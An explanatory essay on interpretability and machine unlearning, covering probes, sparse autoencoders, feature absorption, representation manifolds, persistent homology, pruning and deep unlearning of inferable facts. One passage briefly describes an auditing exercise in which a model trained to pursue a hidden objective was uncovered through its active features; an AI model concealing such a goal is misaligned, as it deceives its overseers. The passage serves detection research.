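Another of their objections is weaker. They expected words for joy to score below zero on the sadness vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but found them scattered around zero. Park's framework predicts zero, because it treats a word as either having the attribute "sad" or lacking it, and "joyful" lacks it just as "table" does.

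The right angles are therefore poor evidence that training has built a hierarchy into the model. The result for held-out words is better evidence, because it disappeared after shuffling, and it suggests that the words in a category share a direction. But it covers only single tokens at the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method cannot represent that Babe Ruth is a baseball player, because "Babe Ruth" is more than one token. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) makes a similar point about the earlier word-pair method, which cannot handle truthfulness because no particular pairs of words stand for it.

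### What a successful probe leaves open

Researchers have no vocabulary to compare with in the middle layers, so they usually train probes. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a well-known case, a "truth direction" that a single probe can use to separate true statements from false ones across many topics.

However, a probe can succeed by using a concept that is only correlated with the one it is meant to detect. Park, Choe and Veitch imagine training data in which French texts are more often about men. A probe for French could then also pick up maleness, because maleness helps predict the label. Directions computed from word pairs avoid this problem, since the two words in a pair differ only in the concept of interest.

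A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Suppose an activation contains two copies of the same fact, $x = (c, c)$, and later layers read only the second. A probe that reads the first copy will be right every time, but changing that copy has no effect on the output. Deleting the direction that this probe found would therefore leave the copy the model uses intact.

Finally, a linear probe can fit well even when the model represents a quantity along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is the maximum. But the activations for successive counts lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and the probe measured only their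 position along one direction.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) did this after fitting a probe to the release years of songs, films and books in Llama 2-7b. Adding vectors based on what the probe had found shifted the year the model gave towards a chosen target, which shows that later layers respond to this information. It does not show whether they also get the year from somewhere else, which someone trying to remove it would want to know.

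### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without any labels. It is a small network that takes an activation $x$, turns it into a long list of numbers $f$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step is the encoder. Its output has one entry for each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary, and typically many more entries than $x$ has dimensions. The second step is the decoder. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in $f$ and adds up the results. Training minimises a loss such as

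$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. In the second, $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $f$, so the loss rises by $\lambda$ for each feature the autoencoder uses. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly because it changes in jumps, so developers train with smoother substitutes. One dictionary that Li and colleagues studied has about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, of which 41 are active on average. People work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons because each responds to a more consistent set of texts.

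An autoencoder is built on the third form of the hypothesis, so using one does little to test it. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, so it represents even a curve with several features placed along it.

### Features that split and features that absorb

The loss also affects which features appear. For example, let $a$, $d$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "animal", "dog" and "cat". Suppose texts about dogs produce the activation $a + d$ and texts about cats produce $a + c$, and leave out the constants.

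If the dictionary has only one entry for both kinds of text, the best direction lies halfway between $a + d$ and $a + c$, and the squared error is 0.5 on each text. A larger dictionary can store the two separately, with no error. Researchers call this change from one general feature to two specific ones feature splitting.

Now suppose that the dictionary has room for a third entry. It could store the three concepts separately, as $a$, $d$ and $c$. A text about dogs then activates two features, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. Or it could store $a$, $a + d$ and $a + c$. The error is still zero, but a text about dogs now activates only one feature, with a penalty of $\lambda$. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, however small $\lambda$ is. Its "animal" feature activates on aardvarks and other animals without an entry of their own, but not on dogs or cats. In those two cases the specific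 features have absorbed the general one, which is called feature absorption. It is easy to miss, because someone who looked through the texts that activate the "animal" feature would see only animals and reasonably label it "animal". Turning that feature off would leave the animal part of every text about dogs in place.

So the units found depend partly on the size of the dictionary and how heavily its use is penalised. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same family of character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, though some features split by line width. Li and colleagues cite work by Bussmann and others, who trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first and broke them into smaller components. If features can be divided like this, there may be no single correct list of a model's concepts.

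Sceptics can add the warning about barely trained autoencoders that still scored well on common tests. Defenders cite what people have done with the features. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to find it. One team found it quickly by checking which features were active when the model behaved in potentially concerning ways, then reading training data that activated the same features. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand line-breaking without dictionary features and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also concede that dictionaries impose a "complexity tax" by breaking a model into many small pieces. Describing the character count, which is a single curve, took ten features.

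These are good arguments for using autoencoders to find leads to confirm in other ways. Removing a subject from a model is more demanding because it requires a complete list of the relevant features, and a dictionary whose general features have unmarked gaps is least reliable for producing such a list.

### Related features lie close together

Li and colleagues also asked whether features that occur together point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, recorded which features were active within the same block of 256 tokens, and grouped the features by how often they occurred together, without using their directions. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mainly for scientific papers.

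They then trained a classifier to guess a feature's group from its direction alone. It scored 74 standard deviations higher than it did with random directions. With some 16,000 features, even a modest relationship would be highly significant, so this result shows that the relationship is real but doesn't measure how strong it is. Individual features with more similar directions also tended to occur together more often, and this tendency was stronger in layer 12 than in the first layer.

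These results suggest that related features overlap more than random ones, at least among those an autoencoder finds. If so, projecting out one feature, as in the pentagon example, would damage related ones most. Li and colleagues don't explain this arrangement, but neighbouring features may share a component, as $a + d$ and $a + c$ share $a$ in the example above. In that case, some of the closeness would arise because the autoencoder tends to merge general and specific concepts.

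### Why biology has no direction of its own

Even if a model does have a direction for "this is biology", erasing it from every activation would achieve little, as the example of the four animals shows. Projecting out the "animal" direction turns dog into $(¾, -¼, -¼, -¼)$ and cat into $(-¼, ¾, -¼, -¼)$. Neither has any "animal" component left, but the difference between them is still $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, because the category's vector is by construction perpendicular to every difference among its members. A model altered in this way might no longer represent mitosis and meiosis as topics in biology, but it could distinguish them as well as before, and most knowledge of biology consists of such distinctions.

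To make the four animals indistinguishable, we would also have to erase the differences between mammals and birds, dog and cat, and eagle and parrot. Together with "animal" itself, these directions span all four dimensions of the space, so erasing them leaves nothing. The same may be true of a large model. Biology includes species, molecules, organs, methods and the names of biologists. If these come to more than a few thousand features, their directions could easily span a space with 2,048 dimensions, and erasing them all would also erase law and basketball.

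The situation is probably less extreme, because features don't fill the space evenly. Li and colleagues found that feature directions spread much more widely along some axes than others, especially in the middle layers. Perhaps a fairly small number of directions hold most of what is specific to biology. But since related features lie close together, those directions would presumably also hold a good deal of medicine and chemistry.

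## Curves, loops and the topology of representations

The concepts in the last section were mostly things a text either has or lacks, such as being in French. A model also has to represent quantities, such as a year, a place on a map or the number of characters in a line. In the best-studied cases, the activations for successive values of a quantity lie along a bending curve rather than in a single direction, or on a surface if there are two quantities. Researchers call this curve or surface a representation manifold.

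Manifolds fit easily into superposition. Modell writes the activation as

$$x = \phi_1(z_1) + \dots + \phi_m(z_m) + \eta$$

where $z_i$ is the value of the $i$-th concept (say, the year 1975), $\phi_i(z_i)$ is the corresponding point on that concept's manifold, and $\eta$ is everything else. If every manifold is a straight line, this is the additive form of the linear representation hypothesis again.

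### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Many archived emails and court rulings have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to track the line's current length, but its input consists only of tokens, without their lengths. In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which does fit.

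The team wrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 mean vectors. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions held 95% of the variance among the means, and in the first three of these, the twisting curve from the last section looks like a helix. Each of the curve's ten dictionary features covers one stretch of it. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

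Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. If the counts lay on a straight line, with enough space between neighbours to tell them apart despite noise, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers handle such differences badly because they rescale vectors between steps. Giving each count its own dimension would solve this but require 150 dimensions. On a curve that winds through six dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths and neighbours can still be far enough apart. This arrangement causes some interference. As counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls, becomes negative, and then rises again. The team got the same ripples by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its near neighbours and repelling the rest.

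A curve also allows the model to compare two quantities, which it must do to notice that a line is nearly full. An attention head compares vectors by transforming them with its own weights and taking a dot product. With one dimension each, the dot product of count $i$ and line width $k$ is just a multiple of $i \times k$, which grows with both and doesn't peak near the end of a line. Now put the count at angle $i\omega$ on a circle and the width at angle $k\omega$, and let the head rotate the count by a further $s\omega$. The dot product is then

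$$\cos\big((k - i - s)\,\omega\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $s$ characters remain, whatever the width.

The real heads do something very similar. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) of at most about 0.25. A "boundary head" transforms them so that the similarity is close to 1 wherever the count is slightly below the width. A single head would produce similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

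Two tests showed that the model uses the curve. In the ablation test, the team set the activations' components in the character-count subspace to zero in one early layer. Prediction error rose a lot where the next token was a line break and hardly anywhere else. In the substitution test, the team worked in three early layers and at the last two tokens, subtracting the mean vector for the true count of 42 and adding the mean for some other count. The model then broke or continued the line as if the new count were true. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to produce this effect.

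The ablation took away one ability and spared nearly everything else, which is close to what people who want to remove knowledge hope for. But Gurnee and colleagues caution that other features will often share a subspace. They expected less sharing here because the character count is active almost all the time, and superposition favours features that are rarely active together. Knowledge of virology or of a particular person is rarely active, so it probably shares its dimensions with many more features.

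### Where the shapes come from

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) derive the properties of manifolds from two assumptions, one of which is that the values of a quantity correspond one to one with activations, and that a small change in the value produces a small change in the activation. If the range of values is also closed and bounded, the manifold must have the same topology as the quantity. The years of a century should therefore form a curve with two ends, while the dates of the year should form a loop, because 31 December comes just before 1 January. A concept with seven separate values should form seven separate points.

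The other assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the activations is some decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. Two vectors of length one with cosine similarity $g(d^2)$ are a squared distance of $2 - 2g(d^2)$ apart. Since $g(0) = 1$, this is roughly $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ when $d$ is small. Every short step in the value is therefore stretched by the same factor, and adding up the steps gives

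$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{concept}}$$

where $L$ is the length of a path. Distances along the manifold are proportional to distances between the values, even where the curve bends so much that straight-line distances are misleading.

In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, Modell and colleagues moved in steps between neighbouring points to estimate how far along a curve each year of the twentieth century lies. The estimated order of the years matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, colours and dates formed loops, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel.

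None of these shapes was a plain circle or a straight line, and Modell and colleagues suggest that the extra bends are useful. Layers get much of their information through linear readouts. If the years lay along a straight line, such a readout could only rise or fall steadily with the year. To pick out the 1970s, it would have to rise and then fall again, which requires a bend. In a later probe, Modell found readouts of this kind in layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, where the activations for songs, films and books roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The activations for American place names separate many of the states in the same way.

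This theory assumes that the correspondence is continuous and doesn't explain how training produces it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the correspondence to the training text. How often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so the table of these frequencies stays the same if we shift every month by one. The basic components of such a table are sines and cosines, and the slowest-varying pair places the twelve months at equal angles around a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives, for example, that representations of objects in the night sky lie on a sphere.

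Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that mentioned more than one month, and the geometry remained. They prove that this is expected if a hidden variable controls which words occur together. For months, that variable is presumably the time of year, since "January" still occurs near "snow" in sentences that mention no other month. So filtering out the sentences that directly relate some items to one another may not stop a model from learning their arrangement.

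### Is the week a ring or seven points?

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for multi-dimensional features without choosing the concepts in advance. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. A feature counted as truly multi-dimensional only if it could not be split into two independent features, as a place might split into latitude and longitude, or into features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on this criterion, and the members of each lay in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open model.

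They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. To test whether the circle affects the answer, the experimenters moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

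Two results suggest that the ring of weekdays is continuous, with meaningful positions between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the weekday activations in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They found that distances along the curve correlate strongly with distances between the model's outputs. When they moved a late-layer activation along the curve, the output changed smoothly from one day to the next.

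Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the days of the week are only seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the steering at layer 2, which leaves 29 layers to process the result. The output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and switching quickly between days. In their view, late steering looks smooth because so little computation comes after it.

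They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
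- **Uncertainty.** For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring. It did not move around the ring towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** In almost 33,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday, the context moved all seven days together. After the team subtracted this common shift, the points fell into seven clusters.

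I find this evidence for seven states fairly strong, 

although Gupta and colleagues point out several weaknesses. The scores of the weekday names themselves contribute much of the step pattern. Weekdays are also an unusually favourable case, because the concept has only seven values to begin with, and the team did not test continuous ones such as colour. They also cite work by Feucht and others in which a model had a circle for a cyclic concept but did its arithmetic by other means.

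### Persistent homology, step by step

Persistent homology is the usual way to detect a ring in a cloud of points in thousands of dimensions, where one can't look for it by eye as one can in three. It connects points that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records which pieces and loops appear and the range of distances over which each one lasts.

Take seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, like an idealised week. Points $k$ places apart are a distance of $2\sin(\pi k/7)$ from each other, which is 0.868 for neighbours, 1.564 for points two places apart and 1.950 for points three places apart. The Vietoris–Rips construction connects any two points whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides are present. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the following happens:

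| Distance $\varepsilon$ | What changes | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing is connected yet | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 | Neighbours connect into a ring | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 | Triangles form a band along the ring, but the middle stays open | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 | Triangles that span the centre fill the hole | 1 | 0 |

The result is a barcode. Each piece or loop has a bar that runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it vanishes. Here the loop's bar runs from 0.868 to 1.950, a lifetime of 1.082. The bars for six of the seven pieces end at 0.868, when the pieces merge into one, and the last piece never vanishes. Long bars usually indicate real structure and short ones noise. In papers, $H_0$ denotes the pieces and $H_1$ the loops.

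The example also shows that seven averages, one for each day, cannot settle the dispute over the week, because they give the same barcode whether the model has a continuous ring or seven separate states. Distinguishing the two requires many individual activations. With 700 spaced evenly around the circle, the loop would appear at a distance of 0.009, whereas with the same number in seven tight clusters it would still appear only at about 0.87.

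### What it has measured in language models

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four models with 1 to 7 billion weights (TinyLlama, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) through further training on conversations chosen for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. At each checkpoint, they ran the same 750 prompts and recorded the last token's activation in five evenly spaced layers. Their main results come from the second-to-last of these layers.

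The loops changed most at the start. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, the first third of training accounted for more of the change than it did when the team shuffled the order of the checkpoints. The different kinds of training data moved the barcodes in similar directions and differed mainly in how far. For the two that differed most, in Gemma, a few measurements of the loops were 1 to 2 standard deviations apart. That is a large effect, but these were the measurements with the largest differences out of 41, on the pair chosen for differing most. Simpler measures, such as the average distance between points, also detected the early change, although they settled sooner than the loops did. Three of the models continued to refuse only 2–3% of harmful prompts, so the shape of the activations can change without any obvious change in behaviour.

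Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, computed the barcode of a single question, treating the activations of its tokens at one layer as the cloud. Seven numbers from this barcode helped a classifier recognise questions that are ambiguous or lack information. Averaged over eight open models, the classifier's macro-F1 score, which weights all classes equally and has a maximum of 100, was 78.6 on one dataset, compared with 75.5 for the best alternative. On a harder task with nine classes, the scores were 39.4 and 36.6, so both gains were small. Three of the seven numbers describe only the distances at which pieces merge. Jiang and colleagues note that these distances are the same as the edge lengths in the shortest network connecting all the tokens, so this part of the method measures spacing, and calling it topology adds little.

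A third use shows how easily the choice of points can affect the result. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models that reason in a chain, a tree or a graph of steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 67% to 75.5% to 79%, and the average number of loops rose from 0.08 to 0.27 to 0.70. However, the points were vectors for the sentences the models wrote, not the models' activations. Each vector was combined with a code for the step's position, and for graphs this code came from the graph's own connections, so some of the extra loops may come from the code.

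### Why a barcode can mislead

Stretching a shape changes its barcode, which depends on distances, but not its topology. If we squash the seven-point ring to a tenth of its height, it is still a closed ring, but points on opposite sides are now so close that the gaps between them fill almost at once. The longest-lived loop lasts only about 0.02 instead of 1.082. As the last section explained for the output vectors, training doesn't determine distances, so two models that make identical predictions could have very different barcodes.

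Projection can hide structure too. Modell and colleagues showed that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, which look flat in the usual two-dimensional pictures, weave up and down in a third dimension. An apparent gap may also mean only that no prompt happened to land there. Scatter can also hide real gaps. In the web excerpts that Gupta and colleagues used, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. A barcode of the raw activations would probably have missed the seven clusters. They became clear only after the effect of context was subtracted, which reduced the scatter to 0.23.

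Most of the evidence is also correlational. A barcode may change along with a model's behaviour even if the loops don't affect that behaviour. Jiang and colleagues did intervene, and raised the rate at which models declined unsuitable questions from 27% to 51%. But they used topology only to choose similar example questions, then steered the models with an ordinary difference between average activations. In *Learning Coherent Representations*, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026) come closer to manipulating topology itself. They use a training penalty that makes features cover the data's shape in connected patches, but they tried it only on small autoencoders and the token vectors of BERT, an older language model.

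### Where could one cut?

If knowledge lies along a continuous curve, there is no natural gap between what should be removed and what should stay. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, probes for the character count were typically off by about 5, so the activations for 42 and 43 characters must overlap heavily, and removing one would damage the other. This is inferred from the overlap, because Gurnee and colleagues removed only the whole curve, never part of it. The representations of weekdays, however, do appear to have gaps between them.

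Even a gap doesn't make a single value easy to remove. If Monday is at the right-hand end of the idealised ring and we project out its direction, only heights remain. Monday is then at 0, Tuesday at 0.78, Wednesday at 0.97, Thursday at 0.43, Friday at -0.43, Saturday at -0.97 and Sunday at -0.78. All seven days, including Monday, can still be told apart, but the projection has also moved the other six.

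Removing part of a curve would often be the wrong aim. The curve for years holds the values a date can take, and the model presumably uses it for every song, film and book it can date. Erasing the region around 1975 to hide one song's year would affect everything else from that time. To remove only that fact, we would have to break the link between the song and its place on the curve.

Clearly separate clouds can mislead in the opposite way, because the same weights may compute both, like the single weight in the earlier toy network that doubled two opposite features. The line-breaking study found some evidence of this sharing in a real model. Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break in prose also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, it drew the heads' attention away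 and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Of the 180 other character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. These heads therefore serve both prose and code, whose features formed separate groups when researchers sorted Gemma's dictionary by which features occur together.

Those two findings come from different models, however, and neither team measured both how far apart the activations were and how much the weights were shared in the same experiment. None of the persistent-homology studies removed knowledge from a model to check whether the barcode had predicted the damage. No one has yet tested whether knowledge that forms its own piece in activation space is easier to remove.

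## How skills and facts depend on one another

Even if a model's knowledge were divided into separate pieces, each with its own weights, deleting one piece could go wrong in two ways, however carefully we chose the weights. A skill we want to keep may depend on the one we delete, so that both disappear. Or the deleted fact may follow from facts we kept, so that someone can work it out again.

### A skill that networks learn through its parts

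Michaud and colleagues studied the first kind of dependence with a toy task based on parity. A list of bits has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and parity 0 otherwise. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit corresponds to a fixed set of four task bits, which the network has to discover. If only one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of its four task bits. If all four control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all sixteen corresponding task bits. For example, if the four sets contain one, two, zero and three ones, their parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Together they contain six ones, so the overall parity is 0, which is also the parity of the four sets' parities.

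Of 40 networks trained on the four simple tasks together with the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone. Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found fifteen of the sixteen relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. A network that also trains on the simple tasks can look for four bits at a time and then combine the four answers.

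If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, because it can combine the results computed in the first. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster, and 27 of them succeeded, compared with 19 of those with one. Widening the single layer until both kinds had about the same number of weights didn't close the gap. But even the networks with one hidden layer learned faster than those trained only on the composite task, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

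Filtering the simple material out of the training data could therefore remove the advanced skill too. Deleting weights after training has the same problem, because a network that computes the whole from its parts needs the weights for each part. The composite skill also includes the simple ones, because if we set the twelve bits belonging to the other parts to zero, the parity of all sixteen equals the parity of the remaining four.

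Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how often real data produces effects this strong. They point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad corpus of text.

### Unrelated skills in the same neurons

Pruning means removing neurons or other components from a trained network. If each skill had its own neurons, we could make a narrow model by pruning the rest. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two composite parity skills with no task bits in common. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the error on the first skill, then pruned the lowest-scoring neurons first. They pruned as many as they could while 1,000 steps of retraining could still restore the first skill to 98% accuracy. Those steps were too few to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism behind it must have survived the pruning.

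The second skill had often survived too, at least in part, and came back with a little training. The result varied a lot with the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for the first skill permanently removed the second, while in others certain neurons mattered to both. Neither skill needs the other, so this overlap is an accident of training and should be possible to undo.

To do so, the team trained the networks further on the first skill alone, with a penalty called the group lasso added to the loss:

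$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one neuron. The square root gives the length of the vector of these weights, and the pressure to shorten it stays the same however short it gets. The weights of neurons that contribute too little to the first skill therefore shrink to zero. After 10,000 steps, the team could prune more heavily, and they could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning. Gradient routing, covered in a later section, aims for this kind of separation during the original training.

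The penalty worked because the team wanted to keep only one skill and let training degrade the rest. People who want to remove one subject from a general model would have to include everything else worth keeping in the retraining data.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, and the narrow skill was predicting Python code. Removing every neuron in turn would have taken too long, so the team estimated the effect of each removal from the gradient:

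$$\hat{s}_g = \left| \sum_{i \in g} \theta_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

In one comparison, researchers removed half of a model's MLP neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of its residual stream, choosing either those with the lowest attribution scores or a random selection. They then retrained the two pruned models on Python. The model pruned by score did better at first, but by the time it matched the original model's error of about 1.3 nats (a unit of prediction error), the randomly pruned model had nearly caught up, at 1.301.

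Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none that attribution can identify. The qualification matters because, on a logarithmic scale, attribution scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the true effect of removal for neurons, but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream. Selecting dimensions by score was therefore close to selecting them at random. Retraining could also have rebuilt what the random pruning destroyed.

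They acknowledge further limitations. Their pruning method was simple, and a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They did not tune the settings for the language models thoroughly. They also never measured what the pruned models could do apart from Python, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning for Python removes other skills. It does support the conclusion that pruning a general model and retraining it takes less data than training a small Python model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model.

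### When a deleted fact still follows

The second kind of dependence is between facts. If a model knows that A is B's mother and B is C's mother, deleting "A is C's grandmother" achieves little, because the deleted fact follows from the other two. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made this precise. Let $K$ be the set of facts a model knows and $R$ a set of rules for inferring facts from one another. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the set of everything in $K$ together with everything that follows from it by any number of steps. If unlearning removes a set of facts $U$, it has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

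$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R)$$

where $K \setminus U$ is what remains. The set $U$ is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough.

In the example with three people, there are two minimal sets. Each contains the target and one of the two facts about mothers. Now add D, a full sibling of C. The model then knows six facts:

1. A is B's mother.
2. B is C's mother.
3. A is C's grandmother (the target).
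4. C and D are full siblings.
5. B is D's mother.
6. A is D's grandmother.

The rules are that a mother's mother is a grandmother, and that full siblings have the same mother and grandmothers. The target now follows from facts 1 and 2 and also from facts 4 and 6. Fact 2 follows from facts 4 and 5, so deleting it alone doesn't block the first route. There are four minimal sets:

| Deleted along with the target | What remains | Why the target no longer follows |
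|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 2, 5, 6 | No rule leads from D's grandmother to C's |
| 1 and 6 | 2, 4, 5 | Nothing mentions A |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 5, 6 | Nothing mentions C |
| 2, 5 and 6 | 1, 4 | Nothing mentions B's children |

Adding one relative raises the number of additional facts that must be removed from one to two or three. This number also depends heavily on the list of rules. In the first row, B is still the mother of both C and D, so anyone who guesses that they have the same father can restore fact 4 and then the target. The guess is not a strict logical deduction, so it isn't counted, but an attacker could still use it.

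### How far unlearning spreads

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 facts about their family relationships and 300 about their birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for the family relationships. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on the facts, then tried to unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. They measured how much of a minimal set each attempt removed:

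$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Here $U$ is what the model lost, and $U^*$ ranges over the minimal sets. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability, had the best accuracy at a recall of 0.8 or more, at 0.77. The same method could remove the target alone with little loss of accuracy. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient for recall, because the target still follows from what remains whenever recall is below 1.

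However, the methods were given only the target, not the facts that supported it, so any recall beyond the target itself came from damage that happened to spread to those facts. A single target could require the removal of more than ten facts, and a method was unlikely to remove them all by chance. On the two larger models, gradient ascent at this level of recall preserved over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones, which shows that the damage spread to related facts but did not follow the logical connections between them.

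*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares unlearning with editing, which replaces one fact with another. In tests on 13 models, edits often spread too far, especially edits to broad concepts, while unlearning mostly did not spread far enough. The paper's version of unlearning also trained the model on a replacement fact, so it is closer to editing than the other methods here.

An obvious improvement is to work out which supporting facts must go and put them in the forget set. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, did this for facts about the Harry Potter novels. Their procedure questions the model, and also decodes its middle layers, to find chains of facts that support the target. It then looks for the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain, counting the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of deleting it. Suppose the target is that Ron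 and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model is 90% sure that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% sure that he is Ginny's, and for their mother Molly the figures are 80% and 70%. One can infer the target through either parent, so one fact about each must go. The cheapest choice is to delete the two facts about Ginny, at a cost of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. (Confidence is a rough measure of cost, because a model can be very sure of something that nobody needs.)

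They compared three forget sets on two recent open models. The results below are for an unlearning method that also trains on facts the model should keep. The first score is how much unlearning broke the supporting chains, on average, and the second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Model | Forget set | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
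| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all support found | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all support found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

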